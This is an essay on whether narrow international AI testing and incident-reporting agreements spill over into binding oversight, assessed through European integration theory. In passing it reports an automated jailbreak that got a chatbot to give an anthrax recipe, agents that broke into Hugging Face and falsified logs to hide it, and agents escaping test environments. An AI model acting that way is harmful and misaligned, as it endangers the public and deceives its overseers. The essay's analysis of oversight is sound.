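# Whether narrow AI agreements on evaluation or reporting spill over into broader oversight

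## The question and the agreements it concerns

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have signed several limited agreements about frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability of their time. The agreements mostly concern testing these models and sharing information about them. None of them lets anyone keep a model off the market. Some leaders now want to go further. In September 2026 the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, which asks UN members to explore a new international institution for AI. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), 22 political leaders endorsed it.

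If two governments agree only to compare test methods, or only to tell each other about incidents, does that agreement lead them towards binding oversight? After Western European states pooled control of coal and steel in the 1950s, scholars of European integration argued that joint work on one task creates pressure for joint work on others, a process they called spillover. The pressure may come from linked tasks, from lobbies and officials who redirect their demands, or from the joint institution's own proposals. In every version of the argument, a later, stronger agreement counts as spillover only if the limited agreement created the pressure for it.

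The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes a similar path, in which states begin with nonbinding agreements and declarations, and international organisations gradually take up their norms. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies and treated forums for political consensus as places where states can begin negotiating stricter regimes. They added that these forums can also issue informal norms when talks on a stricter body stall or fail. A limited agreement may therefore be a first step, or it may be what states settle for. Both works predate most of the agreements at issue, and neither tests whether states follow the path it describes.

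### Evaluation, reporting and narrow agreements

Evaluation means testing what a model can do or tends to do. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* describes a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests frontier models. Four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax, and it refused. They then ran a custom algorithm that sent it thousands of prompts, until it produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. Such a test measures both whether the model has the dangerous knowledge and how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards. AISI passes its findings to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. Other tests examine what a model tends to do, for example whether it stays within the limits of its task when nobody has prompted it to break them.

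Reporting means disclosing practices, test results or incidents. A company can take its time writing a report on how it manages risk, but the recipient of an incident report may need to act within hours. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that a likely trigger for a report between Washington and Beijing would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. VOA cites a Reuters report of a case of this kind, in which nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to conceal it. The break-in happened during a safety exercise, so an evaluation produced the incident that somebody then had to report.

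A narrow agreement is limited to evaluating AI models or reporting information about them, with no power to restrict them. Some are between governments, which sometimes act through their testing institutes. ITPro's *UK and Australia agree to work more closely on AI security* covers a 2026 memorandum under which the British and Australian institutes will share findings, exchange staff and develop testing practice together. Others are promises that companies make to a single government. In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures, which has no formal enforcement mechanism, according to bdnews24's *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). Governments and companies also sign some texts together, such as the Paris Declaration of November 2026.

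The AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how little authority a narrow arrangement needs in order to function. It has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Still, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026, AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to get access for safety testing, according to The Indian Express. But for a time the Trump administration barred American laboratories from giving AISI early access to models, and it lifted the bar only on 11 October 2026. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), AISI says it does not seek to mandate requirements for developers, though it hopes to establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards.

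### Five levels and three directions

Broader oversight means oversight that has more authority, covers more subjects or binds more states than a narrow agreement does. Authority is the hardest of these to judge at a glance, because diplomatic texts often use strong words for weak commitments. It helps to separate oversight into five levels of increasing authority.

1. Exchanging information. Each party tells the other what it chooses to, and each decides alone what to do about it. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House version, which uses President Trump's preferred term "super intelligence". The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), keeps the ordinary term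 and otherwise matches it closely.

2. Common methods. The parties agree on how to test or report, so that one party's results mean something to another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which links government institutes that work on AI testing, completed its first best practice document in July 2026. According to AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers the choice of benchmarks, the settings that make two evaluations comparable, and ways to draw out a model's full ability.

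3. A duty to test or report. A rule obliges companies or states to do so, and breaking the rule has consequences. The European Union's AI Act imposes safety testing and other requirements on higher-risk AI, and companies that break its rules face fines.

4. Outside verification. Somebody other than the developer checks what the developer has reported, and has the access to do it. No AI agreement between states provides for this yet. The example is a proposal: the Call for Control asks UN members to explore an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed", in the words that Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) quotes.

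5. Power to restrict or stop a model. An authority can bar a release or order a withdrawal. No international AI agreement gives anyone this power. The EU's AI Act has a partial equivalent in its bans on certain uses, such as social scoring, but a ban on a use leaves the underlying model available for everything else.

States need not climb these levels in order. A parliament can oblige companies to report incidents before anyone has agreed on what an incident is. The levels rank commitments by their authority, which depends on whether a party can walk away. A voluntary promise to test therefore does not reach the level of a duty, however firmly it is worded. In the Paris Declaration, developers commit to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", so the commitment falls short of outside verification. They also commit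 to mechanisms for shutting down their own models, but they decide whether to use them.

Oversight can cover more subjects without gaining authority. The September agreement between the United States and China concerned incidents and a general exchange on risks and benefits. On 19 November the two presidents met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, as US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That adds an important subject, but neither government can check the other's conduct.

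The addition of member states is the easiest kind of broadening to count. China and India have both set up institutes similar to AISI, but neither belongs to the Network. Their entry would widen it without changing its guidance. Gains in one respect can also come with losses in another. The Call for Control aims for greater authority than the existing agreements, but in September its endorsers did not include the United States, China, Britain or France.

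### The main agreements

The agreements below matter most for the question. The Call for Control is not among them because it is a proposal, and endorsing it did not set anything up.

| Agreement | Date | Parties | Subject | Level of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit agreement | November 2023 | 28 countries | A shared scientific report on advanced AI | Exchanging information |
| Hiroshima Process reporting framework | Code of conduct October 2023; reporting from February 2025 | G7 governments, and companies that choose to report | Companies' risk and safety practices | Exchanging information |
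| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies at first | Companies' own risk assessments and published safety frameworks | Exchanging information |
| The Network | 2024 | Nine countries and the European Union | Methods for evaluating models | Common methods |
| UK–Australia memorandum | 2026 | Two governments | Joint research and testing practice | Common methods |
| US–China incident channel | September 2026 | Two governments | AI incidents | Exchanging information |
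| Paris Declaration | 9 November 2026 | Nine governments and nine companies | Evaluation, risk management and incident reporting | Common methods |

The level in each row reflects what the parties have bound themselves to in practice. The Seoul companies promised to assess the risks of their models, which would place them higher if the promise were binding. The Paris signatories agreed to work on a common evaluation framework and to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format, which places the declaration among the common methods. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which reproduces the text and the signatures, lists Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI as signatories, but not the US government, China or any Chinese company.

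The parties to each of these agreements, as a group, keep separate AI laws and have exchanged only political promises, so none of the agreements rests on a shared market (a trading area with common rules, so that one member's regulation directly affects firms in the others) or a common legal base (a treaty or constitution that lets an institution make binding rules and a court enforce them). The European Union has both a shared market and a common legal base, but only for its own members. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, finds the same pattern in AI diplomacy generally. Companies and civil society groups take part, but states keep the decisive say over the agenda, the negotiation and the implementation of commitments, which remain soft law (norms without legal force).

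### How to tell spillover from sequence

There were many new AI agreements and alarming AI incidents in 2026, so almost any step toward broader oversight that year followed both an earlier agreement and a recent incident. Four questions help identify the cause.

1. Did the first agreement create a need that the next step met?
2. Did the same people or bodies carry it forward?
3. Did the next step reuse the first one's methods or text?
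4. Would a shock alone have produced it? (A shock is an accident, attack or discovery that raises demand for oversight whether or not an agreement exists.)

The US–China channel suggests what a created need might look like. Triolo told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. A government cannot pass on news that no company has to give it. If Washington or Beijing wrote a reporting rule to make the channel work, that would be spillover, and it would raise oversight from exchanging information to a duty to report. The same rule would not be spillover if it were written in response to a domestic event, such as an AI agent breaking into a hospital. For now the need is a forecast. In mid-November, The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI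 safety talks* quoted an investor, Stephen Wu, asking whether the text even defined an "incident". A few days earlier, Bessent had spoken of the channel without saying whether it was operating, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

Looking at who carried a step forward can help show where it came from. In Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, China's commerce ministry describes a US–China dialogue set up under the two countries' existing trade consultations, with the same leads, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. If any earlier arrangement gave rise to the dialogue, the trade talks are a better candidate than the Network, the AI summits or anything else to do with testing models. Shared personnel are weaker evidence that one AI agreement led to another, because few officials anywhere work on frontier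 models and the same names will turn up in successive agreements whether or not one caused the next.

Reuse of text calls for similar caution. The Paris Declaration's preamble credits the Hiroshima Process, the Seoul commitments and the Call for Control with laying the groundwork, and a later passage recognises the Network's potential role in making evaluation results comparable. Diplomats list earlier initiatives as a courtesy, so a mention proves little. Reuse of methods is better evidence because it takes more effort. If the Paris signatories based their planned shared repository on the Network's guidance, the later agreement would be using work done under the earlier one.

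The question about shocks is the hardest because answering it means judging what would have happened otherwise. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* recounts the weeks before the Call for Control. OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped a test environment, Anthropic and Meta made similar disclosures about their own models, and in September a former Anthropic researcher warned publicly that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade. The Call itself refers to such cases. By then the Network had existed for about two years without producing a comparable demand, so the timing favours the shock as the explanation. An earlier agreement may still have shaped what leaders asked for in response to the shock. One could check whether any of the demands could only have come from the earlier work, and whether states outside the agreement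 reacted the same way as its members.

The four answers are not equally important. The core of the spillover claim is that the first agreement created a need for further oversight. Without such a need, shared personnel and borrowed wording show only that officials used what was already available. If a shock alone would have led to the new oversight, an earlier agreement that supplied its form influenced its design but did not cause it.

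## The spillover thesis and its critics

### Mitrany's separate agencies

The idea that limited cooperation can grow into something larger is older than the European Community. David Mitrany, a Romanian-born scholar who worked in Britain, set it out in *A Working Peace System* (1943). Most writers planning the post-war order wanted a stronger League of Nations or a federation of states. Mitrany objected that governments would have to agree on a constitution before they had agreed on anything to do together. He proposed separate international agencies for separate tasks. Each agency's powers and geographic reach would depend on its task, so railways might need a continental body, shipping one that spanned several continents, and aviation one for the whole world.

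Mitrany did not want the process to end in a federation. He argued that a federal Europe would have a frontier of its own and would repeat the rivalry of nation-states on a larger scale. Rosenboim (2013), who studied his writings of the 1940s, quotes his hope for a political space that would "make frontiers meaningless". He took his models of cooperation from private business as much as from government, and he advised the multinational Unilever. He was also wary of founding a school, writing "I do not represent a theory. I represent an anxiety" in *The Functional Approach to World Organization* (Mitrany, 1948).

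Mitrany's work still contains a causal claim, which the political scientist Schmitter reduces to a loop in *Neo-Neo-Functionalism* (2002). Experts from several countries solve a shared problem, the people who benefit transfer some of their loyalty to the body that helped them, and the next piece of cooperation becomes easier. The loop works only if ordinary people notice a benefit and know which body provided it. That is plausible for an agency that runs a railway or manages a river but much less so for one that compares test methods, and Mitrany's successors looked for a different mechanism.

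### Haas, Lindberg and the pressure to go further

In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), the American political scientist Ernst Haas kept Mitrany's starting point but changed most of the rest of his theory. *Neofunctionalism* (Niemann and Schmitter, 2009) sets out the differences. Mitrany believed that an agency's task determined its form, while Haas, and after him Leon Lindberg, thought that the staff of a joint institution would develop interests of their own and gradually escape the control of the governments that had founded it. Haas and Lindberg studied one region, whereas Mitrany had accepted no territorial limit. They also paid little attention to public opinion because they assumed that voters would tolerate whatever party leaders, unions, business associations and officials agreed among themselves.

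Haas described integration as a process in which political actors shift their loyalties, expectations and activities towards a new centre with authority over the existing states. Lindberg's definition, in his 1963 book on the European Economic Community, was more cautious and did not mention loyalty or an end point. He defined integration as the process by which nations give up "the desire and ability to conduct foreign and domestic policies independently of each other" and make joint decisions or delegate them to new central bodies.

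Neofunctionalists used spillover to explain why integration continues. In Lindberg's version, which Niemann and Schmitter summarise, states have a goal that they can secure only by taking a further joint step, and that step creates the need for another. Spillover requires that states still want the original goal enough to take the next step, because they could instead settle for a worse result. The two fields must also depend closely on each other, and officials and politicians must find the connection convincing, because otherwise it won't lead them to act.

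Early writers used "spillover" for both the pressure to integrate further and any further integration that took place. The second meaning makes the theory impossible to disprove, because every new treaty counts as spillover, whatever caused it.

Haas at first treated spillover as more or less automatic and expected a European political community before the end of the twelve-year transition set by the 1957 Rome treaty. In 1963 Lindberg added the conditions that the first task had to be expansive by nature and the member states had to have the will to proceed. Haas (1961), in *International Integration*, also asked whether techniques developed in Luxembourg, Paris and Brussels could work in Accra, Bangkok and Cairo, or at the United Nations, and he later took the question to the International Labour Organization.

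### From coal and steel to the common market

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty founding the European Coal and Steel Community in April 1951. They gave extensive powers over the two industries to a High Authority, a joint executive that could issue decisions binding on firms. Its first president was Jean Monnet, the French official who had devised the plan. In March 1957 the same six governments signed the Rome treaties, which created the European Economic Community, a common market for almost the whole economy, and Euratom, for joint work on nuclear energy. Haas, whose book came out the following year, thought this looked like the theory at work. Later writers divided spillover into three kinds, a division that Niemann and Ioannou (2012) credit to Jeppe Tranholm-Mikkelsen's work of 1991.

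Functional spillover is pressure that arises because states cannot do the first task well unless they also govern linked tasks jointly. The six members of the European Coal and Steel Community removed tariffs and quotas on coal and steel in 1953. Both goods are heavy, so freight made up a good part of their price, and railways charged for a cross-border trip as two trips, each starting at the expensive short-distance rate. A buyer could therefore still pay extra for foreign steel after the tariffs were gone. The governments had to deal with rail rates or accept that part of their new market would not work. From 1955 they introduced through rates, which treated the whole trip as one. Haas used transport as an example of spillover, and the facts support him, except that the drafters of the 1951 treaty had foreseen the problem and written freight rates into the text, so some of the apparent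 spillover was planned.

The claim that spillover led from freight rates to a general common market is much harder to support. If pressure spreads from one sector to its neighbours, integration should have moved next to transport as a whole and to the fuels that competed with coal. Monnet favoured an extension of roughly that kind, with atomic energy added. The governments took up atomic energy, left conventional fuels and transport out of the coal and steel arrangements, and agreed separately on a general common market. They promised a common transport policy in the Rome treaty, but it made little headway for decades. Sandholtz and Stone Sweet, who defend a revised form of Haas's theory in *Neo-functionalism and Supranational Governance*, cite a study that dates the policy's effective start to 1985. Haas had used transport to illustrate spillover, but the common policy took about thirty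 years to get going.

The limits of coal and steel integration did feature in the debate. Johan Willem Beyen, the Dutch foreign minister, argued in 1955 that integrating one sector at a time tends to solve that sector's problems at the expense of others, and that Europe therefore needed a general market. This is close to functional reasoning. But Beyen had been proposing a customs union since 1952, before the market for coal and steel opened, so experience with that market may have strengthened his argument but was not the source of his goal.

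Political spillover is pressure that arises when interest groups, officials or companies redirect their demands to a joint institution. Once the High Authority was deciding on prices, cartels and investment, producers and trade unions had a reason to organise at its seat in Luxembourg, where they could find allies from other countries and, if they liked the results, ask for more. The best evidence is the conduct of the West German Social Democrats, who voted against the coal and steel treaty but for the Rome treaties. In 1955 Monnet founded an Action Committee that brought them together with other parties and with non-communist unions from all six countries.

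It is uncertain how much of this shift came from coal and steel. The Social Democrats had changed their leader in 1952, and France and West Germany had since settled their quarrel over the Saar, one of the party's objections. Many French manufacturers went into the talks of 1956 afraid of German competition, and French negotiators demanded safeguards on their behalf. Four years of a common steel market had not led French industry to lobby for a larger one. Schmitter concedes that organising across borders proved harder, and more uneven between sectors and classes, than the early theorists had expected.

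Cultivated spillover is pressure that a joint institution creates by proposing new tasks and brokering deals. Haas thought the brokering was very important because governments without a mediator would settle on the least that all could accept. He believed a mediator could persuade them to trade concessions in related fields so that each felt it had gained something in return. He called this "upgrading the common interest."

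Officials of the High Authority did help to bring about the Rome treaties. Pierre Uri, its economist, drafted much of the report that the negotiations were based on, for a committee led by the Belgian foreign minister, Paul-Henri Spaak. Monnet had helped Spaak plan the relaunch, but he was leaving the High Authority by then and had more hope for Euratom than for the common market, which turned out to matter far more.

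The governments themselves tied the issues together. France wanted Euratom and protection for its farmers, while West Germany wanted a market for its industry and insisted on accepting the two treaties only together. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer and Prime Minister Guy Mollet settled several of the hardest points in Paris in November 1956, during the Suez crisis, when France was learning how little it could do without American consent.

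The evidence therefore supports the link from coal and steel to freight rates. It also supports a change of attitude in some parties and unions, though that change has more than one possible cause. People and institutional forms were heavily reused. The Rome treaties repeated the pattern of executive, council, assembly and court, and the three Communities shared the same assembly and court. But the evidence does not show that running a coal and steel market made a general market necessary. The French parliament had voted down a planned European Defence Community in August 1954, and the wish to recover from that defeat explains the timing of the new talks at least as well as spillover does.

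### Scope, authority and Schmitter's other outcomes

The case that made the theory famous was a mixed result. The Commission of the new Economic Community dealt with a far wider range of subjects than the High Authority, but on most of them it could only propose laws for ministers to pass, whereas the High Authority had been able to decide a good deal alone. In 1970 Philippe Schmitter, a former student of Haas, built a model around this kind of divergence. It places outcomes on two axes that can move independently. Scope is the range of issues that states handle jointly, and level is the authority of the joint institutions to decide.

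*The further development of Neofunctionalism until the early 1970s* (Stumpf, 2010) plots the seven outcomes of his scheme on the two axes. In the scheme, "spill-over" is the outcome in which both scope and authority grow. A government may reach that outcome for reasons unrelated to pressure from an earlier agreement.

| Schmitter's name | Scope | Authority | What the states do |
|---|---|---|---|
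| Spill-over | Wider | More | Take on new issues and strengthen the joint body |
| Spill-around | Wider | Unchanged | Take on new issues, often in new bodies that governments control |
| Build-up | Unchanged | More | Give the joint body more power over its existing task |
| Retrench | Narrower | More | Decide more together, on fewer issues |
| Muddle-about | Wider | Less | Let officials discuss more while reducing what they can decide |
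| Spill-back | Narrower | Less | Take back tasks and authority |
| Encapsulation | Unchanged | Unchanged | Make marginal changes and carry on |

The five levels of AI oversight differ in authority. The November understanding between the United States and China on military decisions would be spill-around, since it widened the scope of cooperation without increasing authority. The framework has no separate measure for membership. Schmitter later admitted that neofunctionalists had left enlargement "un-theorized", although each group of new members had upset the existing members' voting rules and informal habits.

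He thought encapsulation was the most likely outcome. When states cooperate to solve a common problem, he wrote, the normal result is a self-contained organisation that provides a service without expanding its tasks or changing its members' sovereignty. Hundreds of such bodies exist, if not thousands. Something has to disturb them before they grow, and he listed four tensions that cooperation itself tends to produce: members doubt whether the benefits are fair, find that they cannot keep one issue apart from the rest, depend on outsiders whom the agreement does not bind, and grow envious when they compare their performance with their partners'.

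In this model, governments that consider their returns fair see no reason to change anything, so a successful agreement tends to stay as it is. Moderately dissatisfied governments are the most likely to push cooperation into new areas or give the centre more resources, while very dissatisfied ones withdraw. The pace of change also has a non-linear effect, since even welcome changes can provoke a defensive reaction when they come faster than officials can absorb them.

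Schmitter also warned that his model predicted very poorly how integration begins and what follows from the first round of decisions. Accident and outside conditions matter most at that stage, mistrust makes negotiators cautious, and withdrawing is easy because nobody has invested much. Typically, a single country defects and halts the process. AI agreements are still at this stage, and Washington's temporary bar on early access for AISI showed how easily one government can interrupt the cooperation. Under the model, one would expect a body like the Network to keep doing its original job. That outcome would take a long time to count as a success for the theory, because nearly every other theory predicts it too.

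He did say what would count against his thesis. If states gave a joint body more authority without any prior tension, the change would not be a consequence of the earlier cooperation. If tensions appeared and nobody did anything to relieve them, the basic assumption would be false.

### De Gaulle, Haas's retreat and the problem of security

By the time Schmitter wrote, events had already damaged the original theory. In 1965 the European Commission proposed giving France the permanent farm financing it wanted in return for giving the Community its own revenue and the European Parliament a larger say over the budget. This was cultivated spillover much as Haas had described it, with a mediator tying a concession to a gain. President Charles de Gaulle refused and withdrew French ministers from the Community's Council for about seven months. They returned in January 1966 under the Luxembourg compromise,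 after which governments seldom outvoted a member that claimed a vital interest. Neofunctionalists had assumed that a government would not risk existing benefits to avoid the next step, but de Gaulle did so and got much of what he wanted.

In 1975 Haas published *The Obsolescence of Regional Integration Theory*, which most readers took as an admission of defeat. Sandholtz and Stone Sweet think they misread it. Haas reported that the range of subjects under Community control had grown since its founding, while its overall level of political integration was unchanged, having risen in some respects and fallen in others. On Schmitter's axes that is closer to spill-around than to failure. Haas gave up on the theory mainly because he thought economic interdependence had outgrown any single region, so governments would have to solve the new problems at a wider level. He softened this verdict before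 his death. In a 2004 introduction to his first book, which Niemann and Schmitter quote, he judged the revised tradition "no longer obsolescent".

Sandholtz and Stone Sweet defend the spillover thesis for this period with statistics. Trade between members, Community legislation, litigation and the number of European lobbying groups all rose steadily through the 1960s and 1970s, while top-level politics appeared stuck. This is good evidence that one leader's boycott does not undo an established system. It is weaker evidence about a new system, because the growth took place under a treaty that already bound all six governments, with a court to enforce it, and de Gaulle never tried to leave.

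Stanley Hoffmann had a more basic objection. In essays of 1964 and 1966, he argued that nationalism and attachment to sovereignty remained stronger after the war than Haas supposed. States would trade gains and losses over tariffs because a gain on one product could make up for a loss on another. They would not do so over defence and foreign policy, where economic gains cannot offset a threat to a state's survival. He also thought that outside events would divide the members, since each had its own relations with Washington and Moscow and would react differently. The defeat of the Defence Community in 1954 and de Gaulle's policies fitted his argument well.

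Neofunctionalists have a partial answer in the abolition of border controls. The members of the European Community wanted people to move freely inside their single market. A state that stops checking passports at its internal borders relies on its neighbours to check them at the external ones, which made a common visa policy hard to avoid. Governments also feared that people refused asylum in one state would apply in the next, which led to a common asylum policy. Immigration and policing are close to the core of sovereignty, and Niemann and Schmitter treat this as one of the stronger cases of functional pressure. However, this spillover started from an economic goal that governments valued highly, and it extended to police cooperation but stopped well short of armies.

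Schmitter concedes most of the remaining points to Hoffmann. He writes that there is very limited room for peaceful manoeuvre in high politics, and that most international organisations will settle into a fixed role long before they reach such matters. He adds that another organisation handled Western Europe's external security throughout, which spared the Community the hardest disputes. An agreement on frontier models has no such protection, because testing models for knowledge of biological weapons involves national security from the start.

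### Bargains between governments

Andrew Moravcsik, an American political scientist, shared Hoffmann's view that governments were in charge but thought they mostly pursued commercial interests. His theory, liberal intergovernmentalism, has three stages. First, domestic groups, above all producers, press their government, and a national position emerges. Governments then bargain with each other, and those with the least need of a deal get the most out of it. Finally, they delegate limited powers to joint institutions so that each can trust the others to keep their word. In *The Choice for Europe* (1998), he applied the theory to five major episodes, from the Rome treaties to the 1992 Maastricht treaty.

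On this account, the common market followed the coal and steel treaty because trade among the six was growing and exporters wanted a larger market, which they would have wanted even without the High Authority. Moravcsik also complained that neofunctionalists could not explain why one government wanted more integration than another. Lindberg had admitted this weakness in 1970, when he and Stuart Scheingold wrote that the theory described domestic politics but did little to explain why national demands differed.

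Sandholtz and Stone Sweet reply that Moravcsik studies only negotiations between governments, where governments are sure to have influence, while most of what the EU does happens between treaties. In telecommunications and air transport, they argue, the Commission brought about earlier and more extensive liberalisation than the member states would have agreed among themselves, partly by organising the firms that stood to gain and using them as allies. Their revised theory centres on these firms. People who trade or work across borders run into national rules and ask for common ones, and removing each barrier exposes another. This process depends on a shared market and a court that governments cannot easily overrule.

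They also accuse Moravcsik of changing his theory so that no outcome could contradict it. In 1995 he described the Community's bodies as "perfectly reactive agents" of the governments. By 1998 he accepted that governments sometimes gave them real independence, to make promises credible, and that unintended consequences could follow. On this later view, if the Commission obeys, governments are in control, and if it disobeys, governments must have wanted an independent enforcer. The complaint is fair, though it applies equally to a neofunctionalist who answers "it depends" when asked whether spillover will occur.

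Moravcsik argued that farm exports and other commercial interests explained de Gaulle's European policy. Lieshout, Segers and van der Vleuten checked the sources for that section and, according to Sandholtz and Stone Sweet, found that 116 of 221 references did not support what he said. This is a serious problem for his account of de Gaulle, but it does not refute the general claim about bargaining, since a de Gaulle moved by national grandeur would still have been defending his government's own purposes.

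Sandholtz and Stone Sweet's own evidence needs the same scrutiny. One of their examples of an enterprising Commission is the European Arrest Warrant, which replaced extradition between members and went beyond what governments had contemplated at their 1999 summit in Tampere. The Commission published the proposal eight days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its officials clearly had a scheme ready, and members' joint work on criminal justice had given them the task of preparing it. But the attacks are the obvious reason that ministers who had been in no hurry agreed within months. Critics have also faulted Sandholtz and Stone Sweet for neglecting the world outside the EU, which matters in this case.

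The two camps have moved quite close together. Haas remarked in 2001 that Moravcsik's core assumptions were identical to his own. Schmitter thinks the theories would be almost indistinguishable if Moravcsik admitted that cross-border companies and associations also shape what governments want. They still disagree about whether governments bring their preferences to the table from home or whether earlier cooperation has already altered those preferences.

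### Failing forward

Monnet expected Europe to be made in crises and to be the sum of the solutions to them, a line that Cox (2015), a former president of the European Parliament, quoted at the start of a lecture. Erik Jones, Daniel Kelemen and Sophie Meunier drew on both of the older theories to turn a similar idea into a theory in *Failing Forward?*, their 2016 article on the euro crisis.

In their sequence, governments with different interests first agree on the least that all can accept, as Moravcsik would expect, and so they build something incomplete. The gaps later produce a crisis. By then the arrangement is hard to dismantle, and governments respond with more integration, as Haas would expect. But they again agree on the minimum, which leads to another crisis. At Maastricht they created a common currency and a central bank without joint bank supervision or a sizeable common budget.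 When the debt crisis came in 2010, they set up a rescue fund and then made the European Central Bank the supervisor of the largest banks, but they left out common deposit insurance, which many economists thought the scheme needed.

This account improves on the older debate because each theory explains a different part of the process. Bargaining explains why each step is small, and the defects of each step explain why another follows. It also answers an old complaint against Haas, that spillover was a "fair weather" process that needed steady growth, because in this account crises drive spillover.

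Two things limit how far the account applies beyond the EU. Governments moved forward in 2012 because leaving the euro looked ruinous. Where members can leave without much harm, the same failure might just as well lead them to give up. Lefkofridi and Schmitter, in *Transcending or Descending?*, also doubted that the crisis would prove as benign as Schmitter's model had suggested, even for the EU. Britain's 2016 vote to leave the EU, a plain case of spill-back, came soon after.

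The other limit is that a crisis supports the spillover thesis only if a gap in the earlier agreement caused it or let it grow. The euro crisis meets this condition, at least in large part, but the Hugging Face break-in does not, because no agreement between governments had created the weakness. An attack that spread because the US–China channel lacked the domestic reporting rules Triolo thought it needed would meet the condition, and the gap would lead to a demand for compulsory reporting.

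### What would separate spillover from bargaining

Both theories can explain why one treaty follows another, so the final text of an agreement does little to decide between them. The useful evidence is what governments wanted beforehand, what went wrong between the two treaties, and who acted first. Sandholtz and Stone Sweet propose several tests of this kind for the EU, such as whether joint bodies regularly produce results that conflict with the known preferences of the most powerful states. These tests, together with Schmitter's conditions and Moravcsik's claims, suggest the following contrasts.

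| Evidence | If spillover is at work | If bargaining explains the step |
|---|---|---|
| Governments' positions before the first agreement | They opposed the later step or had not considered it | They already wanted it |
| The problem that the later step addresses | Officials met it while carrying out the first agreement | It arose elsewhere, for instance from an election, a trade rival or an attack |
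| The joint body's part | Its proposals or alliances changed the result | Governments would have reached the same terms without it |
| The most powerful states | They accept something they had earlier blocked | The result stays within what they wanted all along |
| Similar states outside the agreement | They move later, or not at all | They move at about the same time |
| Differences between fields | Fields with close links to the first task go first | Fields with the largest gains for governments go first |

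The most demanding test of spillover is whether a government that had previously refused an extension later accepts it. Sandholtz and Stone Sweet often insist on this test. They count spillover only when governments formally ratify an extension, and they give particular weight to cases where some of the same governments had blocked it before. To show spillover, a reversal must also come with a documented problem in how the first agreement worked, because a new government or a frightening event can also change a country's position. Minutes, technical reports and staff complaints are better evidence of such a problem than speeches, which ministers write with the outcome already in mind.

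Comparing members with states outside the agreement is the best way to avoid mistaking the effects of a shock for spillover. But states that join early tend to favour cooperation already, and may react faster to a shock for that reason alone. Correcting for this requires knowing their positions before they joined.

The coal and steel case gives mixed results on these tests. The German Social Democrats changed their position, but the Dutch government had wanted a customs union all along. Officials encountered the freight problem through their work, but the planned defence community had failed for reasons unrelated to steel. Even with the archives of six governments, historians still disagree about how much spillover contributed.

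The archives on AI are closed, so most of the evidence will have to come from dated public positions. If a government was already calling for an international inspectorate in 2023, its endorsement of one three years later is not evidence for or against spillover. The evidence would be much stronger if a government that had resisted the idea took part in joint testing, published an account of what the tests could not establish without access to the developers' records, and then asked for that access.

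## What could replace a shared market and a common legal base

The best evidence for spillover comes from six European countries that shared a market and a court. The parties to the AI agreements, as a group, share neither. Whether spillover can work among them depends on what the market and the law contributed to it in Europe, and on whether something else could do the same.

### What the market and the law did in Europe

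Firms that sell abroad have more reason than purely domestic firms to care about differences between national rules, because those differences cost them money. In the 1970s the German retail group Rewe wanted to import Cassis de Dijon, a French blackcurrant liqueur with 15 to 20 per cent alcohol. The German authorities refused because German law required fruit liqueurs to contain at least 25 per cent, and Rewe sued. In 1979 the European Court of Justice, the Community's highest court, ruled that a member state must normally admit a product lawfully sold in another unless it has a good reason to keep it out, such as public health.

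The European Commission built on the ruling with a policy of seeking common rules on matters such as safety and asking governments to accept each other's rules on the rest. In 1985 it proposed nearly 300 measures to complete the single market, and a year later the governments signed the Single European Act, which allowed majority votes on most of them. Lobbying by large companies also contributed, as did the French government's decision to give up trying to expand its economy alone. Still, the shared market gave Rewe a financial reason to act, the Court let it act without the German government's permission, and the Commission turned Rewe's complaint into a general programme.

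The Commission could do this because the Rome treaty gave it a near monopoly on proposing laws. In most fields ministers could pass only laws that the Commission had proposed, and they had to be unanimous to change a proposal against its wishes. The Commission could also take a government to court for breaking the rules.

The Court owed its influence to two cases over small sums. Van Gend en Loos, a Dutch transport firm, imported a chemical from West Germany, and Dutch customs charged it a duty of 8 per cent, up from 3. The firm argued that the Rome treaty forbade governments to raise such duties. The Dutch, Belgian and West German governments replied that a treaty between states gave a private firm no rights it could enforce in court. In 1963 the Court sided with the firm and held that the treaty created rights that national courts had to protect. The next year it decided the case of Flaminio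 Costa, an Italian lawyer who had refused to pay an electricity bill in protest at the nationalisation of the industry. The Court found that only two of the four treaty articles he relied on gave individuals any rights, but it also held that Community law prevailed over national law, including later statutes.

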